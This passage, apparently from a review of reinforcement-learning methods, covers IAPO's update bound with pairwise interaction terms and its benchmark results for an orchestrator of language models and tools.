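where G limits the total size of the rewards in an episode. Here β is twice the maximum number of decisions multiplied by the largest amount of probability that the update moves between actions in any state. With five decisions, the limits for G = 1 are:

| Probability moved per decision | β | Limit with single changes only | Limit with products of two added |
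|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.024 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.718 | 0.218 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 8.682 | 5.557 |

The bound is useful for small updates but not for the largest ones IAPO considers, which can move up to 25%. IAPO therefore also estimates the full gain, with all products included, from new episodes. It accepts an update only if at least one of two cautious estimates is positive. In a small task with six decisions, the estimate based on the bound alone led to a gain of 0.087, and adding the full estimate raised it to 0.356.

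Liu and Xiong tested the method on long-input versions of five benchmarks in mathematics, reading and programming. They trained it with both a low and a high penalty on the text that the models process. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from including the pairwise products.

| Benchmark | Low price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | +17.3 | +2.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +7.2 | +12.9 |
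| GSM8K (mathematics) | +0.6 | +13.0 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 0 | +2.7 |
| DROP (reading) | +1.4 | −0.5 |

Both versions used the same language models, search tool and validation procedure, so this comparison isolates the effect of the added term much better than the tests of QCoFr and Action-Graph Policies. But most settings had only two training runs, and Liu and Xiong did not test a version trained with products of three. The results support adding pairwise effects to individual ones but do not show whether adding effects of larger groups would help further.

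Order also has a different meaning here, because it counts successive decisions by one orchestrator, which can see the results of earlier calls before it decides again. In programming tasks, for example, a tool that tests and repairs code is useful only after a model has written a program. With the products of two, the orchestrator learned to use this tool in all four runs at the low price. Without them, it never proposed the tool, and it called a second programmer instead.
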